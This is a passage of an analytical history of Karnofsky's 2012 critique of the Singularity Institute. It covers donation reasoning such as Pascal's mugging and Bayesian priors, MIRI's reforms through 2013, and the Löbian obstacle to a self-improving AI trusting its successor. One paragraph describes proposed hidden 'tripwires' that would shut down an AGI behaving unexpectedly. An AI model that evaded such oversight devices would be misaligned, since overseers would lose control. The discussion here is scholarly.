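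Yudkowsky also said he had read the beginners' handbook in 2000, when he was founding the institute. If so, the institute lacked someone to carry out the advice more than it lacked the advice itself. One commenter had seen the same thing happen at the Wikimedia Foundation and two other non-profits. He thought it normal for a charity to take years to grow from a band of volunteers into a professional organization, and for everyone involved to feel stupid afterwards. Karnofsky could accept this and still fault the institute, because it claimed to reason much better than ordinary organizations.

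### From a weak organization to weak ideas

Several readers worried less about the poor management itself than that the institute might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. One of them wrote that non-profit management has real experts and good introductory books, and that the institute had made little use of either. Muehlhauser had made the worry harder to dismiss by attributing the poor management to a gap in general rationality, the very ability the institute claimed to have.

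A reader of Muehlhauser's reply argued that planning is to some extent the same skill in every field, so the institute's past failures were evidence that it would also direct research badly. Yudkowsky answered that choosing good mathematical problems is a different skill from managing a non-profit, which he had never claimed to be good at. He added that anyone his writings had not convinced that he could choose such problems should probably fund CFAR instead. One response was that even a very good art critic is not necessarily a good artist.

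Some complaints about the institute matter more than others when judging its ideas. Poor bookkeeping is almost irrelevant to whether an AGI would be dangerous. A habit of blaming critics' reasoning is much more relevant, because people who do that will take longer to correct their mistakes. The shortage of theory is weak evidence either way, since the institute had put most of its effort into finding an audience and had hardly begun the research.

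The institute's track record also matters more when outsiders can't check its claims themselves. Anyone can examine the argument that a machine with badly chosen goals might harm people, and the character of those making the argument should then hardly affect their opinion of it. In objection 1, however, Karnofsky imagined the institute announcing that it had a Friendly design and was about to switch it on. Most people would then have to rely on the institute's judgment, and a record of overconfidence would be a strong reason to object.

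Dismissing the danger from AI in 2012 because the institute was badly run would have been a mistake. In May 2023 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Karnofsky had found that the institute lacked endorsements from people like these. They endorsed its concern about AI, but not its Friendliness theory or its ability to develop one.

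## Whether a donation would reduce the risk

Many supporters of the institute thought it deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its record was poor. Karnofsky often heard them say that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because the institute's goal was so important.

About seven billion people were alive in 2012. If a $1,000 donation had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, it would save 7,000 lives on average, not counting anyone born later. An excellent health charity might have saved one or two lives with the same money. A donor who thought the estimate was 100 times too high would still expect to save 70 lives.

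### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky had coined in 2007. The name alludes to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. If the victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, the stranger can threaten a trillion trillion people, so that refusing would harm a trillion people on average. Whatever probability the victim assigns, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look right.

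Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the supporters' argument, unlike Pascal's Mugging, doesn't depend on invented victims. But nobody knew how likely a donation was to prevent extinction, and the supporters claimed that almost any probability was high enough to justify one. Karnofsky objected to treating the size of the possible benefit as a substitute for evidence.

Karnofsky relied on two GiveWell posts from 2011, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August) and *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (November). The August post criticizes donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as the value of a donation. In Karnofsky's example, he could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A donor who simply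 compared the two numbers would let the child drown.

### Averaging an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect before seeing the estimate. He found a simple version of this on BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored about 4.70 and ranked higher, because three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is perfect.

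Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that the estimate is *e*, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *t*. The adjusted estimate is then

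(*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²).

This is an average of *m* and *e*, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. For example, suppose a donor expects a typical gift to do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular gift would do 10 units, also with a standard deviation of 1. The two numbers get equal weight, so the adjusted estimate is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5.

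Now suppose someone claims that a gift would do 1,000 units of good, but the standard deviation of the error is also 1,000. The adjusted estimate is

(1 + 1,000/1,000²) / (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001.

The claim is 100 times larger than the earlier one, yet it hardly moves the donor from the starting expectation of 1.

GiveWell's examples use a prior mean of 0, which stands for an average donation, and a prior standard deviation of 1. If the estimate and its error are both *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1, then falls as the claimed value grows. A mugger's promise of a million units has an adjusted value of about one millionth of a unit. A donor who gave the promise a 99.99% chance of being worthless, but otherwise took it at face value, would still value it at 100 units. Karnofsky concluded that a discount that sounds very cautious may be much too small.

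The November post shows that a large claim becomes more believable when several independent estimates support it. If *K* independent estimates all give *X*, each with an error of *X*, the adjusted value is *KX*/(*X*² + *K*). For a claim of 10 units, one such estimate gives about 0.1, while 25 give 2. Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to make 25 separate calculations, because they would probably share assumptions. He wanted donors to check a charity's story from many angles, as an investigative journalist would. By this reasoning, the institute could strengthen its case more by passing an outside test than by describing a larger disaster.

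Karnofsky offered this model to illustrate his views, and he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the model. He did not object in principle to choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Amodei explained in the comments that expected value might be the right goal, but that writing down all the probabilities and payoffs was often a bad way to pursue it. He compared that method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

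### Whether the model rules out too much

Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, objected that a normal prior would make some real achievements impossible to believe. In a normal distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks very quickly as the value grows. In the comments on GiveWell's November post, he pointed out that the chance of being more than four standard deviations above the mean is one in tens of thousands, and the chance of being more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions.

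Suppose a charity appears to be seven standard deviations better than average, with a one-in-a-million chance that the evidence is fake. Under a normal prior, fraud is then more than 100,000 times as likely as an excellent charity. More evidence hardly helps, because there is always some small chance of a larger fraud or a deeper mistake. Yet Shulman noted that vaccination in poor countries seemed to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones. A donor with this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccines did far more good than ordinary charity.

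Shulman also derived a conclusion from the prior that he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity could survive for a very long time, anything that cheaply prevents its extinction is immensely valuable. Astronomers had tracked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. But the prior implies that no charity can be immensely valuable, so humanity must have an early end or a cramped future. Shulman thought it ridiculous that someone could learn this just by thinking about charities.

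Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for the number of lives saved. He defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, making very large effects much more probable than under a normal prior. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, thought even this prior gave too little probability to effects as large as those of smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution in farming.

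Karnofsky answered that the choice of distribution mattered less than whether the prior probability of an effect of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. Suppose the probability is 1/*X*². A claim 100 times larger is then 10,000 times less likely, so the probability multiplied by the payoff falls, and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. If the probability is 1/√*X*, the same claim is only 10 times less likely, so exaggerating helps the mugger. He expected his main conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior in which the probability falls faster than *X* rises, but he said he had not proved it.

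Ord also doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, an assumption that greatly affects the result. If the estimate of 1,000 units had an error of 1 instead of 1,000, the formula would give 500.5. If the error grew with the square root of the estimate, as Ord suggested it might, the result would rise towards 2 as the claims got larger and would never fall. Karnofsky replied that for a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay about the same however large the answer, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate.

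Another commenter, Ron Noble, noticed that the model treats great harm as a serious possibility. Before the prior is applied, an estimate of 1,000 units with an error of 1,000 leaves about a 2% chance that the donation does more than 1,000 units of harm. This would be strange for a charity that hands out bed nets, but it is less strange for an organization trying to influence how people build a machine that could kill everyone, since Karnofsky thought the organization's advice might make that disaster more likely.

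GiveWell has kept the general idea without relying on this formula. Critics later urged it to model uncertainty more explicitly to avoid the "optimizer's curse", the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best among many. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with this by adjusting the important inputs skeptically instead of taking data at face value.

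The Bayesian adjustment refutes the argument that any chance of preventing extinction, however small, justifies a donation, because a larger possible benefit doesn't automatically make a donation better. A donor could accept the adjustment and still support work against extinction such as asteroid tracking, where people understand both the danger and how to reduce it. To support the institute, the same donor would need some comparable reason to think that its work reduced the danger from AI.

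### The institute's leaders and tiny probabilities

The institute's leaders didn't accept the supporters' argument either. Karnofsky cited comments by Vassar and Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez, in which they rejected it. They thought people should support the institute only if they believed it was a strong organization with strong arguments. In July, Muehlhauser repeated that Yudkowsky and others didn't argue from small probabilities of a large impact; they claimed that the probability was *not* tiny.

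A single donation can have a tiny chance of making the difference even when the project it supports has a much larger chance of success. Suppose $5 million would let the institute reduce the probability of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 gift is one part in 5,000 of that money, so its share of the reduction is two in a million. Refusing to give because this number is small would be like refusing to vote because one vote rarely decides an election. The mugger's offer is different because it would remain extremely improbable even if everyone on Earth paid him.

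This defense works only if the one percentage point is believable. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's essay, saw no reason to be "absolutely shocked" if people's actions had some very small effect on the risk of extinction, and he thought any such effect would matter enormously. Karnofsky answered that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past projects, but few had delivered it. His prior was therefore skeptical enough to discount even a claimed "1% chance of saving the world".

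Muehlhauser said that a forthcoming post by Steven Kaas would explain some of the problems with Karnofsky's two GiveWell posts. He agreed with Karnofsky's remark in the comments that some of their disagreement came from fairly deep differences in worldview connected with Pascal's mugging. Both still thought the institute needed a substantial chance of doing good, but they disagreed on whether it had one, which depends on its theory and its competence.

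### The case for withholding money

Karnofsky claimed that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding funds was probably better for its own mission than donating. This is a stronger claim than that the money would do more good elsewhere, which is all a donor might conclude from his objections. But he didn't favor cutting off all funding. He thought the case for giving the institute some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

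He argued partly that the institute's approach might increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools. If it did, the enormous stakes would make a donation worse. Suppose a gift has three chances in a million of preventing extinction and four in a million of causing it. The net effect is one extra chance in a million of extinction, or 7,000 deaths on average among seven billion people. A donor cannot determine which of the two chances is larger by multiplying by the number of lives at stake.

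This part of the case depends on Karnofsky's views about Friendliness theory and tool AI, which Yudkowsky disputed. Some of the institute's past spending is a more concrete reason for concern. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser mentioned that the institute had once paid for AGI research by Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI. Donations intended to make AI safer might therefore have sped up its development.

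Karnofsky also argued that withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve, and he thought this justified withholding it even if the institute's approach posed no danger. If donors give because the cause is important and nobody else is working on it, the institute gets the same money whether or not it answers its critics. GiveWell had made a similar point about charities in general in August 2011. If donors reward the highest estimate, a charity has an incentive to announce that it works on the most valuable problem and to keep quiet about anything that might lower the estimate.

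How well the incentive works depends on who withholds the money. The institute would have found it hard to ignore a condition from Peter Thiel, who had supplied much of its income, but losing a $1,000 donation would hardly have affected its budget. The institute also needed to know what would persuade donors to give the money they had withheld. Karnofsky had said what would change his mind, but other donors might have wanted something else.

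### The donor-advised fund

Karnofsky recommended a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, for people determined to reduce the risk of extinction. The donor gives the money now, can usually claim a US tax deduction immediately, and recommends later which charities should receive the money. Karnofsky suggested putting "existential risk" in the fund's name and making clear that the money would go to organizations working on that problem. One person could set up such a fund on behalf of several donors.

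If a donor held the money in a public fund, people could see that it was waiting for a good organization. That might encourage somebody to start one, and the institute could compete for the money too. Other people would not see money in an ordinary savings account, and the donor could more easily spend it on something else.

Muehlhauser asked which charity would administer the fund. He pointed out that the charity would have no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes, though such charities often follow them. After looking into the institutions Karnofsky had named, he agreed that they were unlikely to overrule their clients.

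Waiting has other drawbacks. Months before the essay appeared, a reader, Jonah S., discussed some of them in a comment on GiveWell's August post. He thought that, psychology aside, donating later would do much more good than donating now. But he found that saving money to give later weakened his own interest in giving well. He also thought that people who don't donate miss the chance to learn from following what happens to the money. Donors could reduce both problems by giving a little each year and saving the rest.

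A donor who waited would have had more organizations to choose from. The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, and the University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. But very few people were paid to study the dangers of AI in 2012, so an early gift that kept one good researcher in the field might have done more than a larger gift later.

### Muehlhauser's case for paying for reform

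Muehlhauser agreed that the mission mattered more than the institute. He thought that if somebody started an organization that was just as flexible and better at reducing the risk from AI, the institute should probably close and try to move its donors and best people there. But he thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it.

The institute had already gathered donors, staff and public attention around a problem that few people cared about. It had also learned how to work on a mission that was hard to picture, lay beyond most people's time horizons, sounded like science fiction or apocalyptic religion, and had very few potential researchers to recruit. Muehlhauser believed a new organization would need a lot of time and money to gain the same experience, though he admitted it would start without the institute's bad reputation.

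He also argued that improvement costs money. The institute was quickly becoming more effective and planned further changes, so he thought this was the wrong time to withhold funding. Raising money for such changes was difficult because better management doesn't excite donors.

Muehlhauser's earlier admission that many of the improvements had cost almost nothing weakens this argument. The institute didn't need a larger budget to fix its accounts with advice from a beginners' handbook. It did need enough money to keep Muehlhauser, and it might have lost him if all its donors had left at once. This supports Karnofsky's moderate position, in which the institute would keep some funding but less than it had.

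Muehlhauser's argument also assumes that the institute would continue to improve if donors paid in advance. Donors could have protected themselves by paying in stages, for example by funding one year's salaries and promising to give more once the institute had published a clear statement of its research problems. The institute would then have received the money Muehlhauser wanted and still had an incentive to improve, as Karnofsky wanted.

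### The cause, the organization and the next dollar

The debate often ran together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is reducing the risk from AI an important cause?
- Does the Singularity Institute, taken as a whole, reduce that risk?
- What would change if the institute received one more dollar?

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser agreed most on the importance of the cause. In 2012, as in his post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky took the danger seriously but did not recommend the institute. He called preventing global catastrophes, especially those that might end humanity, "a relatively high-potential cause" and put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs.

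Muehlhauser ranked AI above every other threat to humanity's survival. He argued that avoiding disaster from engineered viruses would give people only a few decades before the next dangerous technology, whereas a Friendly AI could protect them from all the other threats. He also expected AI to be the first such threat people would face. These reasons to care about AI would apply equally to any organization that could do the work.

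Muehlhauser thought that the institute and Bostrom's group at Oxford complemented each other, because the institute was free to do stranger things that brought in new people. He reported that Bostrom had said the same. He also said that people should support the Oxford group's work on AI. A donor who accepted his whole case for the cause could therefore give to the Oxford group instead, without waiting for a new organization or opening a fund.

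An additional dollar can do more or less good than an organization's average dollar. If the first $300,000 of a budget pays for good researchers and the last $100,000 pays for visitors' apartments, the next dollar may do very little good even though the average dollar does some. Because of Muehlhauser's plan for a research team, a new donor had more to fund in 2012 than in early 2011. But if the team never reached the necessary size, a gift towards it might have paid only for more fundraising.

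In a transcript that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn told Karnofsky that he would like to see more research on tools such as "tripwires", automatic devices that would stay hidden from an AGI and shut it down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to say how valuable such tools were in 2011, since nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky answered, "That's exactly my issue though." In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, a discussion of the essay, one LessWrong reader who had last given to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended also suspected that the institute's current work would matter little compared with future work.

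Amodei was even more doubtful that private donors could do much about distant threats. In his comments on the August post, he gave the example of biological warfare, which he considered an enormous potential danger. He thought governments and scientists would have to take most of the useful precautions. He also wrote that until people understood a threat well enough to act on it, a detailed cost-effectiveness calculation was likely to be wrong and they would learn little from it. However, donors can pay for the research needed to gain that understanding. Muehlhauser wanted the institute to employ people to do this research, but in 2012 it was still trying to find them.

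## What the institute changed by 2013, and how much the evaluation caused

By April 2013 the Singularity Institute had a new name, no longer taught rationality or owned a conference, and had made mathematics its main line of research. Karnofsky had complained eleven months earlier that it spent most of its time on things other than AI, but the institute's own documents show that many of the changes began before he published his essay.

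### What had begun before May 2012

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 already proposed to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that the institute could focus on Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and then return to that research. But the plan kept the Singularity Summit. About 1,000 people attended the conference each year, and it was beginning to make a profit, so the institute hoped to expand it outside the United States.

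The plan also listed administrative tasks for the staff, who were to keep a donor database, publish audited accounts and log their work. The institute took its standards for finances and transparency from Charity Navigator, another charity evaluator, and the plan does not mention GiveWell.

Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, later the Director of Development, arrived as interns in April 2011. Muehlhauser became Executive Director that November, after Vassar left to help found a company. According to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*, a post from around that time, the institute had seven staff and almost enough money for the next year if it hired no more researchers.

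In January 2012 Muehlhauser published the first of his monthly reports, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). By then Helm had finished the donor database, and the institute had started to improve its bookkeeping and was training Jesse Liptrap, a long-time donor, to watch its finances as treasurer. Some of the staff were also testing lessons for the new rationality organization. They thought teaching rationality and studying AI under one name confused people, and they expected the new organization to bring in money for work on existential risk.

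*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* already mentions the new leaders, the strategic plan, the monthly updates and the plan to separate rationality training, so the essay cannot have caused them. Karnofsky also wrote that some improvement in the coming years would not surprise him.

Karnofsky could still have prompted these changes, since he had spoken to the staff in February 2011, six months before the plan. In the interview, which GiveWell (2011) published, he questioned the relevance of their publications, which were in philosophy. The August plan made publishing research a top priority, partly because it would "improve the credibility of our organization". That would have been a sensible response to him, but the staff had told him in the interview that they were already trying to publish more, so they may just have been continuing that effort.

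### The separation of rationality training and the sale of the Summit

On 16 July 2012, two months after the essay, Muehlhauser reviewed the institute's progress against its 2011 plan in *Revisiting SI’s 2011 strategic plan* (2012). The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) now had its own website and tax-exempt status and was running retreats. Muehlhauser thought its launch was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year. The launch had also taken so much effort that the rest of the plan was a bit behind. The two organizations still raised money together, and donors to the institute's summer matching drive could earmark their gifts for CFAR (*SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st*, 2012).

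The institute had not planned to give up the Summit. Singularity University, a company that teaches people about fast-changing technologies, offered to buy the conference in late 2011, as Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute decided in mid-2012 to negotiate and, provisionally, to do less outreach. It would have kept running the Summit if the sale had failed.

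Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called that month "the biggest shift in our operations" since the Summit began in 2006. For 12 years the institute had mostly built a movement, in order to find supporters and potential researchers. Muehlhauser now thought it had done this well enough to move on. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) told donors that most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than daily operations.

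Of the institute's large changes, the decision to negotiate a sale of the Summit came closest in time to Karnofsky's essay. In December 2011 Muehlhauser was still choosing professionals to take the next Summit to "the next level", but by mid-2012, after the essay came out, he was willing to sell it. Karnofsky wrote that he suspected the institute's best-known supporters cared more about the Summit than about Friendliness theory, and this may have made the conference look less valuable. But the institute also wanted to concentrate on research and had just received an offer for the conference, so it had enough reason to sell without the essay.

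The institute also agreed to change its name as part of the sale, because Singularity University did not want people to confuse the two organizations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organization's activities can change. The institute therefore chose a general name, like that of the Santa Fe Institute. It added that the name suited its move toward more technical research and that its mission had not changed.

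### The strategy for 2013

MIRI spent dozens of hours planning between January and March 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisors. On 13 April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI doubted that still more outreach would achieve much. Bostrom's group at Oxford was already doing more of it, and a new center was starting at Cambridge. Both had the prestige of a famous university, which MIRI could not match.

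MIRI had done several kinds of research before choosing to focus on mathematics. Its expository papers set out clearly what experts had worked out in conversation or on mailing lists. MIRI had found these papers useful for introducing people to its work, but decided to spend little on them in 2013, partly because Bostrom was writing a book on the subject. MIRI still valued its strategic research, on how technologies might develop and what people could do about them, and Carl Shulman was to spend nearly the whole year on it. But few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because so little of the earlier analysis had been written down.

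Within Friendly AI research, MIRI separated problems that people could already state as mathematics from philosophical ones that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to work out what humans would value on reflection. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones eventually, as Claude Shannon had done in 1948 by defining information mathematically.

MIRI gave two main reasons for starting with the mathematics. It thought it had an advantage in this field because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop it. It also thought mathematicians could understand a well-stated problem quickly and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, commented on a draft of one result within hours after MIRI posted it on its blog.

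This gave MIRI some of the feedback that Karnofsky had found lacking, since professional mathematicians could tell it whether a proof was correct, though not whether the proof would make an AI safer. MIRI was also choosing problems partly by how easily they attracted mathematicians, and there is no particular reason to expect those problems to matter most.

MIRI planned to produce the research through workshops. Each would cost about $5,000 for four to eight people, so MIRI could try several formats and groups before deciding whether to hire anyone. It had held its first workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

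### How a machine could trust its successor

Much of the new mathematics grew out of the old question of how an AI could rewrite its own code without changing its goals. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe. The AI considers building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because a successor it could predict completely would not be much cleverer. So it needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

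Let φ be a statement such as "action *b* is safe", and let □φ mean "T proves φ". For every action the successor might consider, the AI would like T to prove

□φ → φ,

or in words, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". This looks like the least one could ask of a reasoner that trusts its own methods. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. In outline, his proof goes like this:

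1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. It amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
2. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. T can also verify that it has proved ψ, so it proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. T can follow this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Joining this to the previous step, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
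5. T can verify that too, so it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

For example, let φ be "releasing this untested virus is safe". If the AI can prove that a proof of the virus's safety would be reliable, then it can prove that the virus is safe without knowing anything about it. The AI is meant to have the same assurance about every action, so it could prove every action safe, and its safety rule would exclude nothing. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle".

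A self-improving AI can avoid the obstacle if each successor uses a weaker system than the last. Let T₁ be T with the extra assumption that everything T proves is true. An AI that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T. Adding a similar assumption about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An AI that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, but after ten generations the successor uses T and can't approve another that uses T.

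### The first workshop's result

Participants in the November workshop made progress on a related obstacle. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language of this kind can't contain its own definition of truth. If it did, one could write the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. MIRI described the workshop's result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

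The loophole replaces truth with probability. Let Pr(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to a statement φ. Let P be a symbol inside the system's own language, which it uses to talk about those probabilities. The participants showed that a consistent assignment of probabilities exists with the following property, for any statement φ and any fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < Pr(φ) < *b*, then Pr(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

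If the system gives rain a probability of 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it gives rain a probability between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any range that extends to both sides of 0.7, however narrow.

If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5", the system can avoid contradiction only by giving G a probability of exactly 0.5. If it gave G a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that P(G) was less than 0.5 and therefore certain of G, which contradicts the 0.3. If it gave G a probability of 0.8, it would be certain that G was false, which contradicts the 0.8. At 0.5, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501 but can't tell whether it lies below 0.5, so no contradiction arises. The system can know its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly.

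Four people obtained this interesting logical result in about a week. But the proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and gives no practical way to calculate them. The result also concerns truth, whereas the problem of the successor concerns trust in proofs. In March 2013 MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director* told supporters that a similar approach might work against Löb's theorem, but that nobody had explored this yet.

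In April Yudkowsky was still drafting an explanation of the Löbian obstacle for mathematicians. He had intended to begin publishing a series on open problems the previous August, and a reader of *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* asked in late September where it was. But another part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. This was a real change for an organization founded in 2000, though it also shows how little of this research MIRI had published before.

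### The complaints beside the changes

The table sets Karnofsky's six complaints about the organization, and his proposal on tool AI, beside what the institute did.

| Complaint | Change and date | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear arguments | Replies by Yudkowsky (June 2012) and Muehlhauser (July 2012); more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined | Direct for the replies; the 2011 plan already called for more papers |
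| Few impressive endorsements | Three celebrity endorsements on the donation page by July 2012 | Muehlhauser mentioned them in his reply, but did not say that the essay had prompted them |
| Avoiding tests | Monthly reports (from January 2012); cheap trial workshops (from November 2012) | The reports came first; MIRI gave its own reasons for the workshops |
| Unsupported belief in its own rationality | Training moved to CFAR (2012) | Planned in August 2011 |
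| Time spent on other things | CFAR separated (2012); Summit sold (December 2012); mathematics first (April 2013) | Possibly indirect, through donors |
| The theft and weak controls | New treasurer (December 2011); accounts merged (by May 2012); fuller statement (July 2012) | Direct for the statement; the controls came first |
| Neglect of tool AI | Yudkowsky's reply (June 2012), but no change of aim | Direct for the reply |

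Some of these changes only partly addressed Karnofsky's criticisms. The institute stopped teaching rationality when it moved the lessons to CFAR, but this did not test whether its own staff reasoned unusually well. The celebrities were not AI researchers, and an expert's comment on a proof was not an endorsement of MIRI's mission. Karnofsky had also wanted the institute to have clear goals that people could judge it by. Muehlhauser opened the 2013 strategy by saying it was not a detailed strategic plan. He described specific activities but set no target for how much research they should produce.

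Other items in the 2011 plan besides the audit were also unfinished in July 2012. The institute had dropped its goal of five independent board members because Muehlhauser had heard too many stories of large boards that could not get anything done. Staff had no written job descriptions because their roles changed so often.

MIRI did become more willing to report that something had not worked. In its review of outreach in 2013, it estimated how many people had attended its talks and looked for donations or other useful results. Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people interested in doing good as efficiently as possible, had led to some donations, but MIRI had no specific evidence that its talks at universities and companies had reached anyone new. It thought its networking events had achieved almost nothing when the conversation was about superintelligence. Such reporting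 is close to the habit Karnofsky had asked for, though MIRI applied it to outreach, where results are much easier to count than in Friendliness theory.

MIRI still did more than research, according to the same review. It kept Yudkowsky on its payroll while he took time off to write more of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and it gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, the most common answer was this fan fiction, so he planned to give Yudkowsky more time for it in 2014. Karnofsky had listed popular writing among the activities that seemed unconnected to the institute's goals, but MIRI now had some evidence that it helped them find donors and researchers.

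### Further into the theory

MIRI rejected Karnofsky's advice about AI itself. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser allowed that a Friendly AI team might use tool AI as one of its research tools if it found a safe way to do so, but he still thought the world needed specialists in Friendly AI. The 2013 strategy described a stably self-improving AI with humane values as a promising way to reduce the danger, and it did not mention tool AI.

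In June 2014, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) announced that MIRI would further reduce its outreach and, after finishing a few projects, its strategic research. MIRI would leave most of this work to the groups at Oxford and Cambridge and to others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley. It would instead do more technical research on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser wrote that events since April 2013 had made him more confident in this course.

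The institute answered one of Karnofsky's criticisms and made another more pressing when it moved staff from running a conference to proving theorems about self-modifying agents. He had complained that it spent too little time on its theory, but he had also argued that the theory would most likely prove irrelevant and might increase the danger if it had any effect. These criticisms are consistent, since a group can neglect a goal that is itself mistaken. But anyone persuaded by the whole essay would have studied tool AI, or looked for something to test by experiment, before working on Löb's theorem.

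### Whether donors withdrew

Karnofsky had advised people who shared the institute's mission to hold back their money, so a fall in donations would suggest that the essay had some effect. When Muehlhauser wrote his first monthly report in January 2012, the winter drive had raised more than $40,000 and had $60,000 to go, which implies a goal of roughly $100,000. The summer drive, the first after the essay, had a goal of $150,000 and had raised $70,000 when the institute posted a reminder shortly before the 31 July deadline. The next winter drive began on 6 December 2012 and met its goal by 20 January 2013, with $115,000 from donors and an equal match from other supporters, for a total of $230,000.

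In July Muehlhauser called fundraising "a challenge". One donor had not paid a pledge of $46,000, almost a third of the summer goal, despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser did not say why or connect it with Karnofsky. He warned that his reforms would fail unless fundraising improved within three to six months. The winter drive and the sale of the Summit came around the end of that period.

These figures show no widespread loss of donors. Some donors may still have followed Karnofsky's advice, because new donors may have replaced them, and in its winter appeal the institute could promise a move into research that it could not promise earlier. Matching drives also reveal little about a donor as large as Peter Thiel, whose decision could outweigh those of a hundred smaller donors. Still, running out of money was evidently not the reason the institute reformed.

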